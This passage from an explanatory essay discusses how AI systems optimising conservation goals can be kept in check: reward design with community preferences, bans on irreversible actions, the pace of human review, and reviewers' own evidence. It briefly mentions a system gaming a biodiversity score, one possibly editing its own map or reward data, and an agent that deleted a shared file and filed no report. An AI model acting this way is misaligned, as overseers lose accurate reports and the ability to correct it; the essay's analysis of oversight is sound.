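People also disagree about the goal itself. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding local people's preferences to CAPTAIN's reward. Averaging those preferences could produce a compromise nobody wants, and the most vocal or accessible groups could dominate the average. They therefore suggest choosing the plan that is best for the least satisfied group, and giving people several options to debate if no plan suits everyone. They have not yet tried this with a real community.

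### Limits on irreversible action

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears in their model if the machine leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was. They acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. No one could follow this rule literally in an ecosystem, because forests grow, burn and lose species whether or not anyone acts. The rule would also forbid controlled burning and the culling of barred owls.

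A more practical version bans actions that nobody can reverse within a human lifetime, such as clearing old forest or introducing a new species. Suppose 40 of the 100 hectares had been old native forest, and the government banned clearing it. Plantation on the other 60 hectares would bring carbon to 600 and real biodiversity to 52. Nest boxes could not lower the real biodiversity figure, because the ban applies to an action rather than a score. The ban does require an accurate map of old forest that the system cannot edit.

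### Human review

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can keep gaining by regularly updating a machine's incomplete objective. The guarantee holds only if the person knows which attributes matter most at each point and the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world too much between reviews or obstruct changes to its objective.

The limit on speed is difficult to meet in conservation. A system that plants 5 hectares a month finishes the 100 hectares in 20 months. If bird surveys take three years to reveal a decline, reviewers who meet monthly would approve every step before any evidence arrived. They therefore have to set the pace by how fast the ecosystem responds, even if the system could work much faster.

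The Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* describes forest restoration in which people set the goals and decide when to intervene, while AI helps interpret the data. People keep the final decision, but they may still depend on the AI for nearly everything they know about the forest. The agent that deleted the shared file also finished without filing a report, so a reviewer relying on its reports would have missed the damage.

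Reviewers therefore need evidence of their own. In the decorated plantations example, bird counts at sites unknown to the system would have pointed to a real biodiversity of about 20 instead of 60. The government would have to keep those counts out of the system's reward, or the system could learn to raise them too.
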